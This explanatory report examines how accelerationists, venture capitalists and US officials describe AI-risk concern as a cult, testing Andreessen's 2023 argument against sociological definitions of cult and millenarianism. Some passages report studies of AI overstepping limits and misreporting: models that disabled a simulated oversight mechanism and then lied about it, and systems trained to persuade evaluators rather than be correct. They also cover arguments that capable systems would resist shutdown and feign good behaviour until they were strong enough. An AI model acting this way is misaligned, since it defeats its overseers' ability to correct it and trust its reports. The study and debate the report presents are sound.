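# "Doomer cult": how accelerationists, venture capitalists and US officials describe fear of AI as a faith

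## The dispute and the people in it

Since 2023, some investors, technology executives and AI scientists have described the fear that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as a cult, an apocalyptic religion or a hoax. US officials have since joined them. The people they criticize include computer scientists, philosophers, charitable donors and the heads of some of the companies that build the most advanced AI. In this report, the "cult label" means any description of concern about AI risk as a cult, a religion or a faith without evidence. Much of the dispute is about law. Those who use the label mostly want governments to leave AI developers alone, while many of the people they criticize want governments to test the most capable systems, restrict them or slow their development.

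### The claim under attack

The fear is that companies may build AI systems more capable than people, that those systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may be unable to stop them. The most extreme risk, called existential risk, is that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised this worry decades ago, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

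The argument starts from how capable AI could become. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a period of extremely fast AI progress, after which AI systems could outsmart people and would do far more thinking in total than humanity does. The argument would hold equally well if AI reached that point more slowly.

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave. They call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.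 A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but the worry is that a system able to make long plans, spend money and write software could make the same one.

Power, resources and survival usually help an AI system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A capable misaligned system would therefore have a reason to gather power and resources and to resist being switched off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this argument and corrects the common misconception that an AI system would have to be conscious to be dangerous. Companies train AI systems toward more and more complex strategic behaviour, and that behaviour has the same effects whether or not the system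 experiences anything.

For the catastrophe to follow, people must also fail to stop the system. Pessimists answer that a far more intelligent opponent could predict, deceive and exploit the people trying to contain it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study, breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of steps. In 14 chains, from 12 speakers, the argument runs from misaligned goals to the elimination of humanity. Another 6 chains, from 4 speakers, rest on the gap in intelligence alone. The study's version of the first argument includes the premise that most possible goals have no place for humans. The argument doesn't need a premise that strong, since a reader who doubts it can still think that one badly chosen goal in one very capable system would be enough.

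Every step of this argument has opponents. Some experts hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a loss of control would require a system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm. In February 2026 it reported early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at levels that would enable a loss of control. In one laboratory test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report also found that the length of task AI agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so assessments of their abilities quickly become outdated.

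The most systematic check on the experiments came in October 2026, when Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that most of the evidence points toward the danger but comes from artificial settings that may not resemble real use, and that it covers systems available up to mid-2025. Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the modest grade did not come from a panel hostile to the concern. The review neither confirmed nor refuted the theoretical argument.

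People who accept the argument differ widely on the odds. The blogger alex wennerberg (2026) quotes two of them in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, a broader outcome that includes war and other collateral damage as well as death. Both figures are personal judgements, and their variation and imprecision make them easy to criticise.

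### The people who fear it

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Its practitioners work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the AI companies themselves. Their best-known scientific allies are Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher, who led the public warnings in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The two shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who has for years dismissed those warnings as overblown.

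Some of the ideas came from outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The rationalist community grew around his work and the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to improve their own reasoning and like to state beliefs as probabilities. Their shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, "P(doom)", is now in general use.

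Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, overlaps with the rationalists but started from charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Many effective altruists focused on preventing malaria or on the welfare of farm animals. Others, the "longtermists", gave priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe, and AI became one of their main concerns. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which members were on average 32 years old, 69% male and 70% left-leaning, and their politics make the movement a convenient opponent for a Republican administration.

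EA money and people reached the AI companies early. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Scribner also cites *Time* reporters who found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But neither Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Treating EA, AI safety and Anthropic as the same thing is therefore an understandable mistake.

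Some of the people who fear AI also run or work for the companies building it. OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they feared what Google might do with the technology. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI, believing that it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and co-founded Anthropic, which now builds some of the most capable models in the world. *Pacing consensus*, by the writer Robin Sloan (September 2026), quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Critics call it hypocritical to voice such fears and keep building. Building AI would also be strange behaviour for a sect that expects it to end the world, and many critics prefer a different explanation, that the companies talk up the danger to win regulation that would crush their rivals.

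### The people who call it a cult

The opposing camp is known as the accelerationists. The most ideological of them belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and holds that technology, above all AI, should progress as fast as possible. Its name is a jab at effective altruism.

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies and profit when those companies grow, have far more money. The largest one in this dispute is Andreessen Horowitz, which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Y Combinator, led by Garry Tan, gives new startups cash and training in exchange for a share of the company. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a who's who by the news agency AFP, places Andreessen, Tan and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in the camp that wants AI to move faster. Tan says small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety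 rules. AFP reports that Andreessen, the investor David Sacks and their circle fight what they call a well-financed doomsday "cult". It attributes the word to the circle as a whole, so the report doesn't show that every accelerationist has used it. The same circle funds political action committees that back lawmakers of both parties, and Anthropic now leads an effort to match that spending.

Some of these people went into government. Sacks, who also co-hosts the podcast "All-In", became President Trump's AI "czar" in 2025 and remains an adviser. Sriram Krishnan, formerly a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a White House adviser on AI policy. But in the week when Trump said he was not concerned about extinction, US lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits on AI, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

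The camps share more history than their language suggests. Elon Musk was OpenAI's first investor and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, while also building AI companies. Sam Altman ran Y Combinator before devoting himself to OpenAI. Some left-wing critics of the AI industry also say "cult", but with a different target. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) applies the word to the billionaires who promise superintelligence, and wants the public to push back against their power.

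### Where "doomer" came from

The word "doomer" was used about oil before it was used about AI. Barry Popik, who traces the origins of American phrases, found it in regular use from February 2005 on a message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins its final decline. One member proposed ranking the board's writers by outlook. An optimist expected no effects, a moderate expected significant effects that people would survive, and a doomer thought "its all over for the human race".

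Within months, in September 2005, a contributor to the online slang site Urban Dictionary wrote that doomers held a "faith based" belief in humanity's inability to solve the problems it had created, and accused them of group-think. The writer Toby Hemenway likewise compared peak-oil literature to the *Left Behind* novels, which dramatise the biblical end times, as two versions of the same prediction. People who call AI doomers a religion today are reusing a comparison that was applied to earlier doomers long before ChatGPT. This history doesn't show whether the comparison is fair to either group.

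People later applied the word to climate change, and in 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the doomer as a glum man in his twenties who had stopped trying. This added resignation to the word's meaning, though a member of the oil forum had already objected in 2005 that nobody who thought all effort futile would write a book and hundreds of posts about it. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer on an AI safety site, separates three strengths of belief: that extinction by AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable, and that it is inevitable and not worth resisting. Few people worried about AI hold the third view.

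Even insiders define "doomer" differently. The forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* describes how its author assumed the word meant a P(doom) above roughly 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. The post also says that outsiders use the word far more often than the people it describes, frequently as an insult. It suggests "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned" instead, though neither has replaced "doomer".

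Three current uses show how far the meaning has stretched:

- **Someone who expects extinction.** Yudkowsky is the standard example, and the one closest to the sense of 2005.
- **Someone who thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility.** AFP makes Dario Amodei the leading doomer inside the industry. Amodei rejects "doomerism" and, in an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January, complained that much of it used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". The same essay put the world considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.
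- **Someone who wants AI regulated.** Sacks, as Scribner reports, places organisations with links to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules.

The second sense, a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is the most useful. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a magazine article about experts who hold this view, instead uses the word in a sympathetic account of people who generally favour stronger regulation. Sliding from the first sense to the third lets a speaker attribute Yudkowsky's most extreme forecast to anyone who supports a safety test. In a *Politico* poll cited by Nolan and Forlini, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so a loose enough definition of "doomer" would include most of the country.

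### Timeline

- **June 2023:** Andreessen publishes the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which describes the AI-risk movement as a cult.
- **October 2023:** Andreessen publishes *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which lists "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy.
- **2024:** California's legislature passes SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on developers of the costliest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
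- **2025:** Trump revokes Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January and in December directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.
- **September 2026:** Trump calls fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", as Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), and the Defense Department attacks effective altruism by name.

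## What the word "cult" asserts

The word "cult" has several meanings, and people who call AI safety a cult rarely say which one they intend. The oldest is neutral and refers to a specialised body of worship inside a larger religion. Anthropologists use it this way when they speak of the cult of a god or a saint, such as the Marian cult within Roman Catholicism. The sociological sense came later. According to Colin Campbell's entry *Cult* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Howard Becker used the word in 1932 for small, short-lived groups with private, mystical beliefs. Other sociologists then used it for any loosely organised group whose beliefs were deviant, meaning only that they departed from what the surrounding society accepted.

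Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge made the idea more precise. The University of Virginia's *Cult Group Controversies* sets out their typology, in which a church is a conventional religious organisation, a sect is a deviant one that keeps traditional beliefs, and a cult is a deviant one with novel beliefs. Cults also differ in how much they ask of people, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements*. An audience cult has consumers and almost no organisation, a client cult provides spiritual services to people who are only moderately committed, and a cult movement tries to meet all its members' spiritual needs.

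In their 1979 essay "Cult Formation", which the sociologist Dawson reprints in *Cults and New Religious Movements*, Bainbridge and Stark argue that cults offer "compensators". People want some things that nobody can show to be available, such as eternal life, so they accept beliefs and instructions that promise the reward later, or somewhere nobody can check. Bainbridge and Stark compare these compensators to an IOU. Religions offer very general compensators with supernatural backing, while cults offer "novel and exotic" ones that need not be supernatural, so a cult need not be a religion.

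A promise that AI will soon abolish death looks a lot like a compensator, but a forecast that AI will kill everyone doesn't, because it offers nothing that anybody wants. Counting believers' hope of helping to save the world as a compensator would make the definition too loose, because anyone who works against a distant danger, such as flooding, has the same kind of hope.

### Why many scholars avoid the word

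Campbell, citing James T. Richardson's 1993 article on definitions of "cult", says that careless use by the media and by opponents of particular groups has made the sociological concept increasingly hard to use. San Diego State University's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* describes how opponents of a group they call a cult say "brainwash" instead of "teach" and "compound" instead of "community". Many scholars therefore use "new religious movement", which refers to roughly the same groups without condemning them.

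The term "new religious movement" has its own faults. Some of the groups are old, and many are not religious in the traditional sense. The term hasn't caught on with the public either. Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *'Cult' Rhetoric in the 21st Century*, report a 2021 survey with more than 2,000 responses. "Cult" and "brainwashing" were in common use and had negative connotations, which fits earlier experiments on the effect of the word "cult". "New religious movement" and "minority religion" were more neutral and less familiar, and one respondent defined "new religious movement" as "literally the same as a Cult". People commenting on the survey's advertisements also used cult language when arguing about whether COVID-19 was dangerous.

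Thomas and Graham-Hyde prefer "minority religion" as a scholarly term, but they also criticise their own field, whose researchers often trusted current members and dismissed former ones as biased. Some former members who suffered harm find "cult" an empowering word for what happened to them. Some groups do control and damage people, but a listener can't tell from the word "cult" whether the speaker has found evidence of that or merely dislikes the group.

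### Thought reform

The popular picture of a cult comes more from psychiatry than from sociology. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied political re-education in China in the 1950s, identified cults by a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion called thought reform, and exploitation of members by the leader and an inner circle.

Lifton listed eight marks of thought reform. The group controls what members hear and say ("milieu control"), and its leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous ("mystical manipulation"). It demands purity and makes members confess. It claims scientific authority for its doctrine ("sacred science") and reduces complicated questions to slogans ("loading the language"). Members learn to distrust their own experience when it contradicts the doctrine ("doctrine over person"). The group also treats outsiders as having no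 right to exist, usually in a metaphorical sense ("dispensing of existence").

Some of these marks appear in a weak form in almost any group. Rationalists use a lot of jargon, for example, but so do surgeons. Milieu control is less likely to arise by accident, so it would be much stronger evidence of a cult. A definition from a 1985 conference, quoted in *Cults, Coercion, and Contumely*, likewise requires more than excessive devotion. The group must also use unethical or coercive techniques of control, and there must be actual or possible harm to members, their families or the community.

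Even the idea of thought reform is in dispute. Social scientists have largely rejected coercion as an explanation of why people join new religions, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. The Conversation's *What is a cult* gives the best-known reason, which is the sociologist Eileen Barker's finding that very few recruits joined the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, even though it isolated them and showered them with attention. Her finding is evidence against irresistible brainwashing, but it doesn't show that people who did join were free to leave or that nobody exploited them.

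### Millenarianism

Critics of AI safety often have in mind a narrower comparison to millenarianism, the belief that the world will soon be totally transformed and that a devoted group will bring this about or survive it. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The encyclopedia article *Millenarism* defines such movements by the salvation they expect. It is total, because the new world will be perfect and not merely better, and ultimate, because nothing will reverse it. It will come soon, on earth, and to the faithful as a group. Most of these movements expect a catastrophe before the redemption, though some expect only one of the two. Believers also think that history follows a fixed plan that divides humanity into the saved and the rest.

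The belief doesn't have to involve a god. *Millenarianism* (2021), from CenSAMM, a British research centre on apocalyptic movements, cites strands of Marxism and the Nazis' thousand-year Reich as secular cases. It also sets out the scholar Catherine Wessinger's types of millennialism. Catastrophic millennialists expect the present order to perish before a better one replaces it. Progressive millennialists work to improve the world step by step. Avertive millennialists think people can prevent the catastrophe if they respond in the right way.

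Fear of AI partly fits this scheme. Human extinction would be total, final and collective, and some of the people who forecast it expect it soon. Andreessen's 2023 essay relies on a checklist of this kind. But a forecast of extinction alone includes neither salvation nor a chosen people, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill those who had predicted it. The forecast also does not usually follow a fixed plan. People who campaign for safety tests think the tests could change the outcome, which puts them nearest to Wessinger's avertive type. Those who also expect a well-behaved superintelligence to end disease and scarcity come closer to the full pattern.

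The avertive type would include every campaign against a large danger if applied carelessly. CenSAMM partly guards against this by looking for secular movements that borrow religious themes. It also notes that liberal political writers have used millenarian language to portray rivals on the left and right as fanatics.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who says "cult" may be making any of four claims: that the belief resembles an end-times story, that no evidence could refute it, that a group controls its members or cuts them off from other people, or that the belief leads to violence. Each claim needs its own evidence.

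The claim about content is the easiest to establish, because a critic only has to compare what people who fear AI have written with Revelation or the literature of the movements CenSAMM describes. A fair comparison would also count the differences and check whether other forecasts of disaster, such as those about pandemics or climate, fit the pattern equally well.

To show that a belief is beyond refutation, a critic would look at whether believers say in advance what would change their minds, and whether they move the date after a failed prediction and stay just as confident. In the same collection as Bainbridge and Stark's essay, Roy Wallis describes groups whose members took a hostile response from a stranger in the street as confirmation that the world was evil. The argument about AI has a troubling parallel. A sufficiently cunning system might behave well until it was strong enough to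 stop pretending, so good behaviour can't fully reassure anyone who holds the theory. If believers counted every well-behaved system as further proof of hidden malice, the charge would be fair. But researchers can test whether a system acts differently when it appears to be unobserved. Experiments of this general kind have produced mixed results, and the people who fear AI have reported them as mixed.

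Many millenarian beliefs are easy to refute. The Children of God, one of Wallis's examples, expected the Tribulation to begin in 1989 and Jesus to return in 1993. A prediction with a date can be tested, so a strong case that a belief is millenarian in content may weaken the case that it is irrefutable.

Showing that a group is organised like a cult requires evidence about its members' lives. Wallis describes groups that were "total institutions", which filled nearly all of a member's day and often broke the member's ties with family, friends and career. Members of the Peoples Temple, Jim Jones's group, signed over their homes and pay. Relevant evidence would include financial records, rules about outside contact and accounts of what happened to people who left. Former members are essential witnesses, but they are not a random sample. Thomas and Graham-Hyde cite an estimate that only about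 0.23% of former members of new religions in the United Kingdom criticise them publicly. Official tours and enthusiastic current members can mislead a researcher just as badly.

Whether the word "cult" fits also depends on which group it is applied to. Research on new religions usually finds a small, highly committed core and a much larger number of people with looser ties. A single shared house where a leader controlled the residents could be a cult in Lifton's sense, but that would not make cults of the university laboratories, charities and rival companies where other people work on AI safety.

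The relevant evidence about conduct is crimes, plans for crimes and teaching that excuses them. A critic would have to show that the belief raises the risk of violence, for example because members think that saving humanity justifies anything. That worry is reasonable about any cause with enormous stakes. One violent believer would not be enough evidence, since large movements of every kind contain some violent people. Nor would a resemblance to millenarianism, because some millenarian groups take up arms, some withdraw quietly and others deliberately befriend outsiders.

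### AI forecasts and apocalyptic religion

Scholars first compared ideas about AI to apocalyptic religion when writing about AI optimists. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) describes three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci, a scholar of religion, found all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

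In those books the source of alienation is the body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. The new world is virtual, and intelligent machines live there alongside people who cannot die because they have copied their minds into computers. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect to bring back the dead as simulations. They do not appeal to God, but they believe that evolution and the exponential growth of computing make this outcome inevitable, so technological progress takes the place of a divine plan. Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest", so outsiders are not the only people who describe it in religious language.

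In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) uses Japan as a comparison, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas give robots a place in a sacred natural world without people having to escape the body first. This suggests that a society's religious background influences which machine futures appeal to it. It doesn't show which futures will happen. Geraci sets that question aside and argues that these ideas deserve public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate.

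Later work also addressed fear of AI. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a 2018 conference in Bedford, England, at the former home of a community that had waited for Christ's return. They present AI as something people both hope for and fear, either as a way for humans to become like gods or as a violent end for humanity. In the same symposium, Beth Singler traces both attitudes to anxiety. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, view AI itself as a millenarian project, since the goal of matching human intelligence always seems to lie in the future. On that reading, the people building AI are at least as millenarian as the people worried about it. Accelerationists who use the parallel with millenarianism to dismiss fear ought to be uneasy about promises of abundance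 too, and critics have described effective accelerationism as a creed.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, applies the comparison directly to "AI doomers". Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six in the AI version only by combining the beliefs of two groups. The prophecy of minds freed from bodies and the final age of abundance come mostly from optimists, while the threat to survival comes from pessimists. Thelot also attributes to doomers the belief that the coming cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise", though they are trying to prevent it.

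Thelot concludes from the resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. This is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin rather than by the reasons for it. An ancient anxiety might explain why a story about dangerous machines spreads easily, but it doesn't show whether a particular machine is dangerous.

A better argument starts from the record of failed predictions. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions of apocalyptic events, and another forecast of the same kind deserves very little confidence. Whether the AI forecast is of that kind depends on how people arrived at it. Most of the predictions on the list come from the Abrahamic religions, whereas the argument about AI depends on claims about training and behaviour that outsiders can examine. The record is also biased towards failures,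 because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. Even so, more than 200 failures are a good reason to ask for evidence as well as conviction.

### Cult, hoax, psyop and paid alarmism

Opponents of AI safety also accuse it of dishonesty, calling it a hoax, a "psyop" or paid alarmism. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the people behind it must believe the story is false. A psyop, short for psychological operation, is an organised attempt to influence a population. Its planners have a hidden purpose, but the people who pass the message on may believe it, and it may even be true. Paid alarmism, the charge that money explains the warnings, is the vaguest of the three, because a donor might be paying people to give warnings they don't believe or funding people who believed them already.

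Calling a group a cult assumes that its members are sincere, while calling their message a hoax assumes that they are lying. Both charges can't be true of the same people at the same time, but they can be true of different people if cynical leaders deceive sincere followers. Bainbridge and Stark allow for both kinds of leader. One of their models treats the founder of a cult as mentally ill and convinced by the vision, and another treats the founder as an entrepreneur with a product to sell. A critic who uses both words therefore has to say who is deceiving whom.

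Private messages in which researchers mocked their own warnings would also support the hoax charge and undermine the claim that those researchers belonged to a cult. A researcher who gave up a large salary because of the danger would look sincere, but so could either a cult member or an ordinary person with a well-founded fear. If a critic calls the same people fanatics one week and frauds the next, at least one description is wrong, and the critic may not have looked closely enough to know which.

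### Three hard cases

After 1945, scientists who had helped to build the atomic bomb warned that it could destroy civilisation. Some of them contributed to a 1946 book, *One World or None*. They also founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which in 1947 put a clock on its cover, set to seven minutes to midnight. Their beliefs fit the avertive type well. They thought catastrophe was imminent, demanded that humanity change its ways and, in some cases, hoped for lasting peace under world government. No nuclear war has followed, and because the warning was conditional, its defenders can credit treaties, deterrence or luck. Yet almost nobody would call these scientists a cult. They lived ordinary lives, argued in public and could cite the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence.

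That last point is a real difference from AI, since nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system escape control. But this is an objection about evidence, and a sceptic can make it without mentioning religion. A real danger can also attract cults. Lifton thought that nuclear war was a genuine threat and that cults drew on it.

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, an American who claimed contact with other worlds, predicted a great flood and promised her followers rescue by flying saucers, but neither came. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, reported that the group then believed more firmly and began to seek converts. The book became the standard evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens a doomsday belief. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from newly opened archives that Martin instead recanted, the group dissolved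 and its efforts to win converts stopped. The researchers had also interfered with the group. According to Bunk, a history site, Riecken quickly gained high status among the believers, who called him "Brother Henry".

Kelly is one independent scholar, and other movements have survived their failures. *Millenarism* describes outbreaks in Andalusia that recurred about every ten years for more than seventy years. But if Kelly is right, even Martin's followers, the textbook doomsday group, changed their minds in response to evidence, which makes them a poor example for critics who argue that AI doomers never will.

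The last case is imaginary. A leader in a mountain valley controls forty followers, reads their letters, takes their wages and teaches them that a flood will punish the wicked. The followers threaten anyone who argues, and no evidence would change their minds. The group also says that the dam above the valley will break in spring, and it does. Every part of the cult charge was true, and so was the forecast. The neighbours had good reason not to take the leader's word for it, but they should still have inspected the dam.

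Proving the whole charge against AI safety would also establish little about the forecast. The believers' testimony, including their stated odds of disaster, would lose most of its weight, because a thousand people who repeat a leader's opinion amount to one witness. Proof that they ignored all contrary evidence would remove a reason to trust their judgement, but it would not be a reason to think AI safe. Bainbridge and Stark similarly do not assume, in their psychopathology model of cults, that a cult's ideas are "necessarily wrong or insane", even when the founder is ill. Proof of the charge would not change the results of experiments on AI systems or the strength of the argument about misaligned goals. Anyone who wanted to know whether advanced AI is dangerous would still have to examine both.

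## Andreessen's 2023 argument, premise by premise

On 6 June 2023 Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of almost 7,000 words, on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The essay considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last. He makes the cult charge in his answer to the first. SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023) reported on the day the essay appeared that he had placed AI doomers in "apocalypse cults".

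Andreessen doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it has seven:

1. Important new technologies provoke moral panics, and AI is provoking one now.
2. Campaigns for new rules unite sincere "Baptists" with self-interested "bootleggers", and the bootleggers win.
3. AI is code without wants, so the idea that it will decide to kill people is a category error.
4. The people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.
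5. They call for measures that require violence.
6. "AI risk" has become a millenarian cult.
7. Its beliefs should therefore not determine the law.

Most of these premises are about the people who fear AI, and only premises 3 and 4 are about AI and the evidence of danger. If AI cannot pursue goals, the fear is mistaken, and panic, money and religion help explain why people hold it. But those explanations would not make an AI that can pursue goals harmless.

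A more modest version of the argument is that a legislature shouldn't accept enormous harms, including the use of force, on the basis of a claim that nobody can test. This version depends on premises 4 and 5, doesn't require AI to be harmless, and is harder to answer.

### Moral panics

Andreessen describes a moral panic as a "social contagion" that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He says every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has caused such a panic, and he cites Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. He concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

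The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where those people were in the archive. In 1974, for instance, chemists correctly warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. A collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Judging how much weight a warning deserves would require counting the correct ones too, and comparing the evidence behind each.

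Calling the fear a panic also assumes part of the answer. Andreessen says a moral panic is irrational by nature because it inflates what may be a legitimate concern. But judging whether a concern is inflated requires some idea of how large the danger is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Baptists and bootleggers

For his second premise, Andreessen borrows a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle recalls joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some of the companies they regulated feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

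Yandle's example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut. Regulators are content because the laws are easy to administer.

Yandle stated the theory more exactly in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, because neither a moral appeal nor campaign money is enough alone. Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics.

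Bootleggers care most about the details of a rule. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, costly equipment that removes pollution from exhaust gas, even if they burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did groups tied to the dirtier coal of the eastern United States, because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner coal from the West.

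Andreessen moves the story from Sunday closing to national Prohibition in the 1920s, but this hardly matters because bootleggers profited from both. His central use of the model is also sound. He says that the heads of AI companies are bootleggers if they stand to make more money under rules that keep out startups and open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use. As in Yandle's examples, such rules can set stricter limits for new entrants than for existing companies, or require a technology that the existing companies already own.

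But Andreessen also says that the bootleggers win while the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. In Yandle's model, though, both groups get something they want. When court decisions and regulators put millions of acres of federal forest off limits to protect the northern spotted owl, environmentalists got the protected habitat they had asked for. Lumber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81% from a year earlier. The alliance also doesn't always succeed. Yandle ended his 1983 article by noting that bootleggers and Baptists had perhaps been agitating for a century, yet the saloon was still open, usually even on Sundays.

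Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger". He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably one, and says that universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay such people. Yandle's bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, usually because it limits competition. A researcher with a grant profits from continued concern about AI, and a law that removed the danger might end the grant. That conflict of interest can still bias the researcher's judgement, but it differs from the bootlegger's. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

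The model doesn't show whether a danger is real. Andreessen accepts this when he says that bootleggers use Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". The model also applies to people who oppose regulation. Yandle wrote that both regulation and reform relieve some people and burden others. An investor in AI startups stands to profit from light rules, while engineers who sincerely expect AI to cure diseases can supply the moral case for them. The model is most useful for examining a particular bill, because a reader can check whether the bill's duties fall harder on newcomers than on established companies.

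### A promise to judge the merits

After describing the two groups, Andreessen says it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider their arguments on the merits. He does this for jobs, explaining how higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves people with more to spend and so creates new work. Even Jacobs, who is scathing about most of the essay, credits him with addressing the question.

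Andreessen spends a few short paragraphs on two objections to the fear that AI will cause human extinction, that AI has no wants and that the fear is untestable. He then writes that his opponents' position is so unscientific and extreme that he will question their motives after all, and he spends more words on those motives than on the two objections.

Andreessen suggests that scientists who helped build AI and now warn about it may be boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". He says that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that the existence of a cult explains the most extreme believers.

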